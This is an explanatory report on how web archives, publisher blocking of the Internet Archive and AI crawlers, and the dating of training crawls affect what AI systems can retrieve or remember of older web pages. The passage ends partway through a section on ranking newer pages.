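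Graham said the breakdown affected home pages, not the separate crawling of articles. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026), a reconstruction of news from that summer, partly supports this. GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world, stopped collecting between June 14 and July 2, 2025, and Klimin tried to fill the gap with articles from the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl. Among the recovered articles with an exact publication time, the median delay between publication and capture by the Wayback Machine was 5.7 hours.

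Klimin looked for 5,548 news sources and recovered usable articles from 4,301, or 78%. Another 529 had no archived addresses, and 713 had addresses but no retrievable text. The 281,620 articles are about 14% of the number GDELT would normally have recorded, but Klimin set out to collect only about 30%, so the 14% does not measure how much the archives held. The Internet Archive also uses GDELT to find news links, so the outage may have reduced the number of articles saved. Without a similar test from before May, the study cannot show whether article crawling had slowed.

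The archive can be very large and still have such gaps. In September 2025, while coverage of news home pages was low, Alam and Graham reported that the Wayback Machine was adding more than 1.8 billion addresses a day. Publishers' restrictions have since become another obstacle. According to Techdirt, more than 340 local US news sites were limiting the Internet Archive's access by May 2026.

### Can AI systems use archived copies?

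Developers can get old copies of web pages from Common Crawl to train language models. But the Wayback Machine is "built for human readers" and uses rate limits, filtering and monitoring to prevent abuse, Graham wrote in Techdirt in February 2026. These controls would make it hard for a company to copy the archive on a large scale for training or a search index.

Retrieval also requires a way to find a page by its content, but the Wayback Machine works mainly by address. A user enters a page's address and chooses a date. Rosch's *Internet Archive's Wayback Machine Launches Full-Text Search...Sort Of* reports that the Internet Archive tried several times to add keyword search, but none of the early versions worked well enough to become permanent. A 2016 test version could not find particular words on particular pages (infoDOCKET, 2016). Some small collections now have their own search pages.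 Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* lists one collection with more than 38,000 items from FiveThirtyEight, a news site that Disney deleted, and another with 1,670 pages of energy advice from the US government.

Other archives offer full-text search. Readers can search the whole UK government web archive by word or phrase, as The National Archives' *Tips for searching for an archived website* explains. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for libraries and other institutions, makes the text of a new crawl searchable after seven days, according to its *New Full-Text Search Software Release*. Researchers who hold their own archive files can build a search index with SolrWayback, a free program that Johnston (2026) describes in *Searching and Exploring the Archived Web with SolrWayback*.

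Search can also work on a much larger collection. Lazzaroni and colleagues built an index that finds an exact phrase among all 1.36 billion news articles in a median of 6.5 milliseconds. An AI system could use such an index, although matching exact phrases is cruder than ranking pages by relevance. The Wayback Machine is far larger, with more than a trillion archived pages according to Infra Finder's *Wayback Machine*, though many are repeated captures of the same address.

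AI agents can already fetch individual snapshots. One connector, *Wayback Machine*, returns the text of the snapshot closest to a chosen date and can list the captures from a whole website. An agent that finds a dead link can use the connector to recover the page, but the agent first needs the name of the site, from a live page, the user or the model's training. Archived copies are therefore much easier to use for checking a known source than for discovering a forgotten one.

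In September 2026, Graham said that waves of automated requests had hit the Wayback Machine and that its protections sometimes blocked real readers (Sakis, 2026, *Wayback Machine 429*). The server counts requests by network address, so one heavy user can cause everyone who shares that address to lose access. An AI service that sent many users' requests through a few addresses would probably reach the limits quickly.

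### Saving pages and repairing links

Save Page Now, a service of the Internet Archive, lets anyone submit an address for capture. It can preserve a page the crawler would have missed, but someone has to recognize the risk in time. Yorulmazlar (2026), in *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving*, used a free program to automatically submit pages and images from the website of a former school in Tehran about six times a day. The site had already lost its older pages in a redesign.

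The program ran about 580 times in three months, for roughly four hours each time. A full pass would have taken 10 to 12 hours, so it submitted the pages in random order to give each a similar chance of being saved. It saved some of them more than fifty times, whether or not they had changed. The hosting service then switched the program off because nobody had edited its code for 60 days, and Yorulmazlar noticed only 12 days later. The program also did not fully check whether the snapshots were complete. Yorulmazlar proposes that website software should save the old version automatically whenever an owner makes a significant change, which would avoid most of the repetition.

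IndexNow addresses late discovery by letting a website notify search engines when a page appears, changes or disappears. The Internet Archive has joined to receive these notices. Microsoft Bing's *Look How Far We've Come* describes the aim as capturing pages as close as possible to the moment of change. However, Website Spec's *IndexNow* explains that the site has to send the notice. Owners of neglected sites, whose pages may be at particular risk, are unlikely to set it up. A notice also doesn't get the crawler past a login or a paywall.

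In the largest repair effort, bots replace dead links on Wikipedia and related sites with links to archived snapshots. The project had fixed more than 30 million links by April 2026, according to the Internet Archive. This also makes archived pages easier for AI systems to reach, because the snapshots' addresses now appear on live pages that crawlers visit often. The bots can only repair a link if a snapshot exists, and it is unclear how often one does. Alam and Graham show an estimate that two thirds of Wikipedia's dead links are rescued, but mark it "Unreliable!!!"

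A vanished page may still be online at a new address. FABLE, a research project at the University of Michigan, looks for these addresses using search engines, old redirects and patterns in how a site has changed its addresses. When Meehan manually checked the 217 archived sites, 52% still had their content at the original address, 7% had it at a new one, and 41% were no longer online anywhere. Even a perfect tool would therefore have found only about one in seven of the sites missing from their original addresses.

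## Why are publishers shutting out archives and AI crawlers?

Hundreds of news sites now restrict the Internet Archive, mainly because their publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from it without paying. Even more sites block the AI companies' own crawlers. Blocking those crawlers soon affects AI answers, because the companies can no longer fetch the pages. The effect of blocking the Archive comes later, when the original pages go offline and nobody has a copy.

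### Which news sites restrict the Internet Archive

In January 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. were limiting the Archive's access. They checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites in a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. About 80% of the 241 belonged to USA Today Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett, so only about 50 had other owners.

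By May, the number of sites limiting the Internet Archive's access had reached 382 in ten countries, with 93% of them in the United States (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*). Of these, 342 were local outlets, many of them owned by five chains: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns the last two, so a few companies made the decision for newspapers across the country.

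The increase of 141 sites may partly reflect a wider search. Deck and Tameez found some of the new sites outside Welsh's database, and they added the crawler name Heritrix to their search after confirming that it belonged to the Archive. Some of the 141 may therefore already have had their rules in January.

The count also includes rules that may do nothing. Publishers disallow "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", one of the names on the list, because they believe it is the Archive's, but Mark Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine does not use it. A site that disallows only this name has signaled that it wants to keep the Archive out but has not stopped the Archive's crawlers. The Intercept (2023) found that the Times disallowed a crawler called ia_archiver, whose connection to the Archive was already unclear.

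### What each restriction does to snapshots

Counting the publishers that block the Archive in robots.txt misses those that restrict it in other ways. The effect on old and new snapshots depends on the method used.

| Restriction | New snapshots | Snapshots already in the Archive |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | Stop, if the rule has the right name and the crawler obeys | Stay available |
| Block at the server | Stop, even if the crawler would ignore robots.txt | Stay available |
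| Removal from the Archive's interface or data feed | May continue, but the public cannot find them there | Disappear from public view, though the Archive may keep the files |
| Paywall | Show only what a visitor without an account sees | Full copies from before the paywall stay available |

The second and third columns describe each restriction on its own, but publishers can combine restrictions. The Times told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, meaning its servers refuse them. At the end of 2025 it also added one of them, archive.org_bot, to its robots.txt file, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

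Neither step affects files already on the Archive's computers. The Archive could hide old snapshots whenever a site changes its robots.txt, but the developer Nick Heer, quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), notes that it does not match its policy on archived pages to the original site's rules.

The Guardian instead had its articles excluded from the Archive's APIs, the interfaces through which software requests data, and from the Wayback Machine's list of addresses. Its home pages and topic pages still appear there, so readers can see which headlines it displayed on a given day but may be unable to open the articles.

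The Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles, including bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Internet Archive, according to an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

Apart from The Guardian's method, these restrictions mainly affect articles published after they began. An article from 2015 may be safe in the Archive while one from 2026 has no copy there. This gap will matter more as the 2026 articles age and some go offline. In Alam's terms, pages that an archive would have rescued will instead vanish.

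### The publishers' case

Publishers pay reporters to produce articles, and many now want AI companies to pay to use those articles. Deck and Tameez report that more than 60 of Alden's dailies carried an editorial in July 2025 calling on AI companies to get permission and pay fair compensation. Alden's two chains and The New York Times are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Publishers can sell old articles too, and The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) describes their back catalogues as a hot commodity for AI training.

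A free copy in the Internet Archive could weaken a publisher's block on AI crawlers and its ability to sell content to AI companies. If a publisher refuses OpenAI's crawler but lets the Archive copy the same article, an AI company might fetch it from the Archive. In MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, a Times spokesperson objected that the Wayback Machine provides "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, also worried about the many smaller firms building AI products.

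Robert Hahn, The Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, said AI companies look for well-structured collections of text and called the Archive's API "an obvious place to plug their own machines into." He considered the Wayback Machine itself less risky, so The Guardian began with the API and left some pages visible.

According to Hackaday (2026), the Baltimore Banner feared that chatbots would cite its work improperly, a concern unrelated to payment. An AI system that finds an article in the Archive may cite the Archive's address and send readers there instead of to the newspaper.

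As of May 2026, no news publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. Deck said many publishers acted preemptively and could not point to a particular company. The discussion site Reddit, however, has said it found AI companies taking its content this way.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the Times has no record of someone copying its articles from the Archive. Those requests go to the Archive's servers, so the Archive is better placed to notice. In September 2026, Graham described waves of automated requests to the Archive, but they don't show who was responsible or whether the purpose was to train AI.

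### The archivists' reply

The digital rights group EFF compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. A publisher can change or delete an article on its own website without telling anyone, but a copy held by someone else lets readers check the original text. More than 200 journalists have signed a statement supporting the work of the Internet Archive, which counts more than 100 news articles a month that cite or rely on its snapshots.

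Publishers can keep their own archives, but these are not always complete. In one anecdote from Graham, who is an interested party, a senior researcher at the Times told him that its staff had found material in the Wayback Machine that they could not find in the newspaper's own archives.

Publishers in financial trouble may be less reliable at preserving their own articles. Keierleber (2026) reported in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that McClatchy's executives told employees in November 2026 that local journalism, which had long supported the company, was no longer a viable business. If such a chain has blocked the Archive and later closes a newspaper's website, the most likely backup will not exist.

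Graham also disputes that the Archive is an easy source for AI companies. The Archive has technical limits on bulk copying, and its terms of use allow only scholarship and research. He says the Archive is talking with many publishers about their concerns.

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argues that blocking the Archive won't stop AI training but will cause parts of the journalistic record to disappear. Whether the block limits training depends on what else a publisher has closed. If its articles remain open to AI crawlers or Common Crawl, blocking the Archive protects very little. If it has closed those routes, the Archive could be one of the few left, and the publisher has a better reason to worry about it. In both cases, the block still removes part of the journalistic record.

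The dispute has also reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardized robots.txt. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble warned that some companies want to build their business models into the IETF's technical standards, which could restrict archives and researchers as well as AI companies.

### How many sites block AI crawlers

Large AI companies now give separate names to crawlers with different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's request calls for it.

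Restrictions spread quickly after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would follow robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), the best-known early study, examined about 14,000 websites used in common training datasets. In one of these datasets, C4, robots.txt restricted about 5% of the text, while terms of service restricted 45%. Lawyers write those terms for people to read, so a crawler may copy a page without detecting the owner's objection.

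A more recent count comes from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), which used robots.txt files fetched in September 2025 from the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot, 9.5% fully blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User, and only 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

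Young companies that want attention rarely block any of these crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, drew a random sample from a startup directory and could read the robots.txt rules of 569 sites in October 2026. Of these, 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler and three blocked an AI search crawler. The researchers sell measurements of visibility in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules in advance, and anyone can check a robots.txt file.

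This difference could affect the age of the available evidence. Blocking a whole site removes both old and new pages, so it shifts the balance toward newer pages only if the closed sites tend to have older pages than the open ones. That seems likely when established newspapers close decades of articles while startups leave months-old sites open. Neither study recorded the age of the pages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

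Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, which found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Mehri and colleagues note that in one of these studies, compliance varied between types of crawlers and fell as the rules became stricter. AI companies can also obtain text from a site that blocks their training crawlers without breaking its rules. If a site refuses GPTBot but allows ChatGPT-User, its text can end up in a conversation, and OpenAI may later train a model on that conversation.

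### Reputable and unreliable news sites

The sites that block AI crawlers differ from the rest in quality as well as age. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using classifications from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets' accuracy and political leaning. They fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven locations around the world and checked it for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

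Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. More than a quarter of misinformation sites had no valid file, which normally leaves crawlers free to visit. If sites without a valid file are counted as open, the shares across all working sites are about 58% and 7%.

Popularity explains part of the gap in blocking between reliable and unreliable sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the two groups had similar blocking patterns among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differed among less popular ones. Larger organizations may have more staff to maintain blocking rules and more valuable articles to protect. The study does not separate these factors from reliability, so it cannot show that a site's reliability causes it to block crawlers.

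The researchers also tested whether sites refuse AI crawlers at the server. They requested each home page under an ordinary research name, then under two crawler names associated with Anthropic, and noted which sites refused only the requests under the crawler names.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt disallows at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Server refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
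| Server refuses Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

The gap disappears for ClaudeBot, so the headline comparison overstates how much more open misinformation sites are in practice, at least to this crawler. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites whose servers refused both names also disallowed both in robots.txt. Some owners may not know about the refusals, because a firewall or hosting service can block crawlers even if the site's robots.txt has no rule against them.

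Old robots.txt files that the researchers took from the Internet Archive show that the share of reputable sites disallowing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

After the first rush to block AI crawlers, publishers mostly added more crawlers to their existing lists. About 53% of reputable sites disallowed GPTBot in both May 2024 and May 2025, while the share that disallowed ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42%. Publishers also reacted to news about particular companies. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler had ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access disallowed it completely.

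Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in a sample of 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. They also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any errors in those ratings would affect both studies.

### Does the skew reach the training data?

Differences in what crawlers can access may not produce equal differences in what models learn. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for an effect by comparing the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, an English training dataset made from Common Crawl. Text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the total. This decline happened as blocks spread, but the share would also have fallen if the crawls had collected more text from other kinds of sites. The researchers do not claim that the blocks caused the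 change.

Researchers found no general decline in the quality of FineWeb's text. A model that scores how educational a text is rated 8.3% of it highly before 2022 and 9.7% since then. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so it could rise even as reliable news became scarcer. Developers also filter and weight their training text, which can reduce or worsen the effect of a skewed crawl.

Older crawls reduce the loss of training data because developers can still use copies made before sites blocked the crawler. In FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the most educational pages in FineWeb, more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Common Crawl cannot collect new copies from these sites while the blocks remain and its crawler obeys them. Their training text will therefore grow older, whereas other parts of the evidence base lean toward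 recent pages.

A retrieval system that depends on visiting the live site has no stored copies to fall back on. By May 2025, 45% of reputable news sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, close to the 53% that disallowed GPTBot. If a newspaper disallows both, the system cannot open its articles to check or cite them.

### Who gets access through licences

Licensing deals reopen some of these sites, but only to the companies that sign them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times of London, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed those of other AI companies. They attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. In 2023, OpenAI announced an agreement with Axel Springer, the publisher of Bild, and in 2024 it announced one with News Corp, which owns the first three newspapers.

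The answer to a historical question may therefore depend on which company's product someone uses. If the best account of a 2012 court case is in The Times, OpenAI's system may be able to read it while a competitor has to rely on a blog post or a later summary. The two systems could then cite different evidence even if they rank sources equally well.

A robots.txt file shows whether a crawler may visit, but not how many years of articles a licence covers or whether the AI company may use them for training, answers or both. A publisher can also send licensed articles through a private feed, which doesn't appear in robots.txt. Outside researchers can therefore see that access is unequal, but they cannot measure how much old news each company has.

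Developers of open models have fewer ways to make up for the missing articles. A publisher's licence with OpenAI does not give other developers access to the articles, and a developer who relies on Common Crawl gets only the articles Common Crawl collected before a newspaper blocked its crawler.

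## What do models keep from older web pages in their training data?

Developers still train models on Common Crawl releases from as far back as 2013, which include pages that owners have since deleted or closed to crawlers. How much an old page affects a model depends on which crawls developers choose, how they remove duplicates and how much newer text covers the same subject.

### Three dates for every page

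A page in a training set has a crawl date, a writing date and a period it describes. A biography of a 1920s politician, written in 2009, might enter Common Crawl in 2023. Developers often know only the crawl date, which does not show how old the page is. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models, each trained on one year of crawls. They warn that a crawl from any year also contains older, long-lived pages.

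Pages can also discuss years before they were written. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The data ran to December 2023, but the year these phrases mentioned most often was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in a smaller second stage. Many of the pages may be newer than that, since a page written in 2020 can discuss 2008.

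### From many crawls to one training set

Developers' choices affect the mix of dates in training data, as the making of FineWeb shows. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with 96 Common Crawl releases. Filters similar to those used for Olmo 3 left about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

The next step was to remove near-duplicates. At first, Penedo and colleagues compared all the crawls, from newest to oldest, and dropped text from an older crawl if a newer one already contained it. Only 4 trillion tokens remained. The process removed about 460 billion tokens from one late-2013 crawl and kept 31 billion.

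Most of the removed text still had a near-copy in a later crawl, so it was not lost. Surprisingly, a model trained on the remaining text did worse than one trained on the removed text. Inspection showed that the remaining text also contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Text that appears in one old crawl and never again must include many deleted pages, so much of what disappears from the web may have little value. But later crawls also miss pages that are still online, and average quality does not measure how many good pages were among the bad ones.

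Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates only within each crawl. This kept 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. It also gave more weight to pages that stay online for a long time, as this example with invented numbers shows.

| Page | Crawls that collected it | Copies left after comparing pages within each crawl | Copies left after comparing all crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since 2014 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
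| Deleted in 2015 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One figure corrected in 2020 | 40 | 24 old, 16 corrected | 1 corrected |

The last column applies if developers keep the newest copy, as the Olmo 3 team did. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same rule, which left fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020. Developers can also combine the two approaches. For *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset in many languages, they kept one copy of each text but recorded how many there had been, so that they could later give repeated text more weight.

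In 2017, Common Crawl began to visit addresses within two links of the million most popular sites. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that the number of different sites doubled that year in one training dataset and tripled in two others. A developer who drops the crawls from before 2017 therefore loses older pages and changes the selection of sites.

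Quality filters seem to affect the mix of dates less. Thomas and colleagues found that average quality scores barely changed from year to year in two of the three datasets. However, they scored pages that had passed the filters, so a filter could still have removed more pages from some years than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that educational scores in FineWeb rose slightly from 2022 onward, which suggests a small advantage for newer text.

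### Why a model can match older text than its cutoff suggests

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that this date can be misleading. The paper defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches best.

To find each model's effective cutoff, researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be lower for text that resembles the training data. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

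Models trained on the Pile, an older public dataset, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that model's training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

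Cheng and colleagues identified two causes. New crawls contain old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites, and one crawl from 2023 held versions dating back to 2016. Deduplication also missed many copies that differed only in small details, such as spacing or citation numbers. The Pile avoided the problem because its developers had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without those extra copies, had an earlier effective cutoff.

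The result was different for *New York Times* articles. Models trained on the Pile predicted articles less well starting with those published in early 2020, when the Pile's crawl data ended. Articles usually stay as published, so the training data contains few older versions of them. The problem mainly affects pages that change, such as encyclopedia entries, price lists and tax guides.

Newer models show even larger gaps. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test and obtained dates of May 2019 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and September 2018 for OLMo 2 with 7 billion, although the training data for both ran to December 2023. The test's Wikipedia versions end in April 2023, so it could not have returned a later date, but this explains only eight months of each gap, and both gaps are longer than four and a half years.

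A second test gave much later dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues had models continue phrases such as "In 2021 there" and found the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". Across 13 models, this year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average. For Llama 3.1 it was 2022, three years later than the date from the Wikipedia test. A model's training text therefore has no single effective date, since the model can use the right tense for 2022 while matching a 2019 version of a Wikipedia article.

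Thomas and colleagues found another sign that later crawls contain older text. They trained a small model on each year of crawls and tested it on every other year. The models did worse as the gap between the years grew, and their performance fell more on crawls from after the training year than on crawls from before it. This difference would make sense if a 2022 crawl still holds many pages from 2015, since a 2015 crawl cannot hold any from 2022.

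### Events just before the cutoff

Recent text is plentiful in training data because every crawl collects the pages that are online at the time, and link rot has already removed many older ones. Thomas and colleagues also found that the typical document grew longer over the years, and that AI-written text seems to have increased since late 2022.

Text about recent events is much scarcer. A model whose training data ends a month after an election has only that month's coverage, whereas by 2024 a 2020 election had generated four years of news reports, court rulings, books and encyclopedia entries. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found a related delay in models trained on successive monthly crawls. The models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best after training on crawls from several years later. The researchers suggest that a lag in Common Crawl's copies of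 Wikipedia could be one reason.

Anthropic publishes two dates for its Claude models, one for the end of the training data and one up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The second date can be several months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed January 2026 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and July 2025 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, both dates were January 2026.

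Tests of recall are harder to interpret. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models with questions about notable world events and found a clear drop in accuracy for events from 2023 to 2025. But some of those events happened after the models' training cutoffs, so the drop does not measure how thinly the training data covered the last months before the cutoffs.

A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that answered that it had no information from November 2023 onward. When the researchers' prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced details of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. Training data collected after the main crawl, such as users' ratings of answers, can add a small amount of later information.

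### When a model gives the older fact by default

If a fact changed shortly before the cutoff, a model may have learned both versions but still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* with 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of government, company chiefs and sports coaches. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names.

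The old name scored higher in about 53% of all cases, but often because the model had not learned the new one well. Hossain and colleagues therefore kept only the cases in which the model gave the new name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model, the old name scored higher without a date in the question and the new name scored higher with one. In the three larger models, this pattern was most common for changes in 2020 and 2021.

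A reform in Vietnam provides a more demanding test. On July 1, 2025, the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, which changed thousands of addresses at once. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province certain old addresses now belong to. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, meaning that when the question mentioned it, they gave the new province for at least half of the addresses.

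When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 models gave only the new province for 11% of the addresses or fewer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the new province for 52%, while GPT-5.5 gave only the old one every time. Adding a month and year to the question raised the share of answers with only the new province to 100% for six models, but two weaker models reached only 14% and 20%.

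Where the date appeared also mattered. Many chat products put today's date in the system prompt, the background instructions users don't see. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. With reasoning on and "as of" a date in the question, 7 of 8 models never gave the old province alone. These follow-up tests used 80 addresses and one run per setting.

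The questions probably encouraged some of the old answers because their addresses included districts that no longer existed. When Phan and Nguyen used the new names of wards, the smallest local areas, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. The wording therefore explains much more of the effect in some models than in others.

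A plausible cause is that there were decades of text about the old provinces and only months of text about the new ones. Neither study tested this directly. Doing so would require varying the amounts of old and new text in a model's training data.

A search system that favors newer pages can push the answer toward the current fact. Phan and Nguyen also gave models an old and a new passage about the same place. Small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had. The second group also included larger models from other companies, so knowledge of the reform may not fully explain the difference. A model that gives an old fact from memory may not repeat it when it can read a current source.

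### What happens when developers train only on newer crawls

Developers usually train a new model from scratch on many crawls together. Continuing to train an existing model as new crawls arrive takes less compute, but the model may get worse at predicting older text, which researchers call forgetting.

Li and colleagues measured how well models retain older web text, using 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the oldest crawl, then on each later one in turn. When they used only new text at each step, perplexity on the older crawls was about 9% higher than for a model trained on all the months together. When half of the text at each step came from earlier crawls, a method called replay, the difference fell below 1%, but the model performed slightly worse on the newest crawl.

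The value of replaying old text depends on the subject. Replay improved results on answers from a mathematics forum, for which crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful. It worsened results on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library.

Performance declined less on Wikipedia facts than on the older crawls as a whole. Models trained without replaying older data remained competitive even on facts that had not changed, probably because later pages repeated them. If a fact appeared only on a page that was then deleted, later crawls don't contain it, so the model trains on it again only if developers replay old data.

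### Models trained only on text from before a set date

Some researchers leave later text out of a model's training data. He, Lv and colleagues did this in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) to test financial forecasts, because a model that has read about a market crash cannot give a fair prediction of it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain year does not reliably solve the problem.

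Other projects use much older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. They compiled 2,344 historical events to test what the model had learned about its own period and whether it had picked up any later knowledge. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish text from before 1918.

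Models trained only on text from before a certain date can reproduce how people wrote about a subject before they knew what happened next, whereas an ordinary model may mix those accounts with later ones. Their training text comes almost entirely from books, newspapers and other printed documents that libraries kept. No collection of the early web is as complete, so a model limited to web text from before, say, 2005 would have to rely on what crawlers and archives happened to save.

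### Can a deleted page live on in a model?

Yes. A deleted page can still influence a model's answers through the copies in old crawls, but the reader cannot check it.

Cheng and colleagues provide the closest evidence that such copies have an effect. They found that several models matched old versions of Wikipedia articles better than the current versions that had replaced them at the same addresses. They could show this because Wikipedia keeps its old versions. Most deleted pages have no such record, so their influence is much harder to test.

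That influence probably depends on repetition. According to earlier research reviewed by Su and colleagues, models learn facts through repeated exposure and do poorly on rare ones. A model may still reproduce a claim from a lost page if many other sites copied it, but it may be unable to reproduce a detail that appeared only on one small site. False claims can persist in the same way, so deleting a page because it was wrong does not correct the models trained on it, and neither does removing its text from the crawls. Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent releases because of copyright concerns, but this cannot change models that developers had already trained.

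A researcher can at least search an open training set for the page's text. Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens for their study. A match shows that the text was in the data, but it does not prove that a particular answer came from that page, especially if other pages made the same claim.

For most commercial models, even this search is impossible. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl as a source and says the company's own crawler collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. It describes the kinds of sites, such as technical documentation and reference works, but does not list individual pages. Someone who has a deleted page's address can look for a copy in the Wayback Machine or an old Common Crawl release, but a model answering from memory cannot reliably supply that address.

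## Do search engines and language models rank newer pages higher?

An old page that is online, unchanged and open to crawlers can still go uncited if newer pages rank above it. Search engines sometimes deliberately rank newer pages higher because, for some questions, those pages are more likely to be right. Language models that rerank search results may also favor newer dates when the question gives no reason to. Several experiments have tried to measure this.

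### A formula that favors newer documents

Li and Croft, in *Time-Based Language Models* (2003), proposed a simple way to take age into account. Their "language models" are far simpler than today's. Each one records how often words occur in a document and gives the probability that the document would produce the words of a query. Li and Croft multiplied this probability by a time prior, a weight that shrinks as the document gets older:

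score = P(query | document) × λe^(−λ × age)

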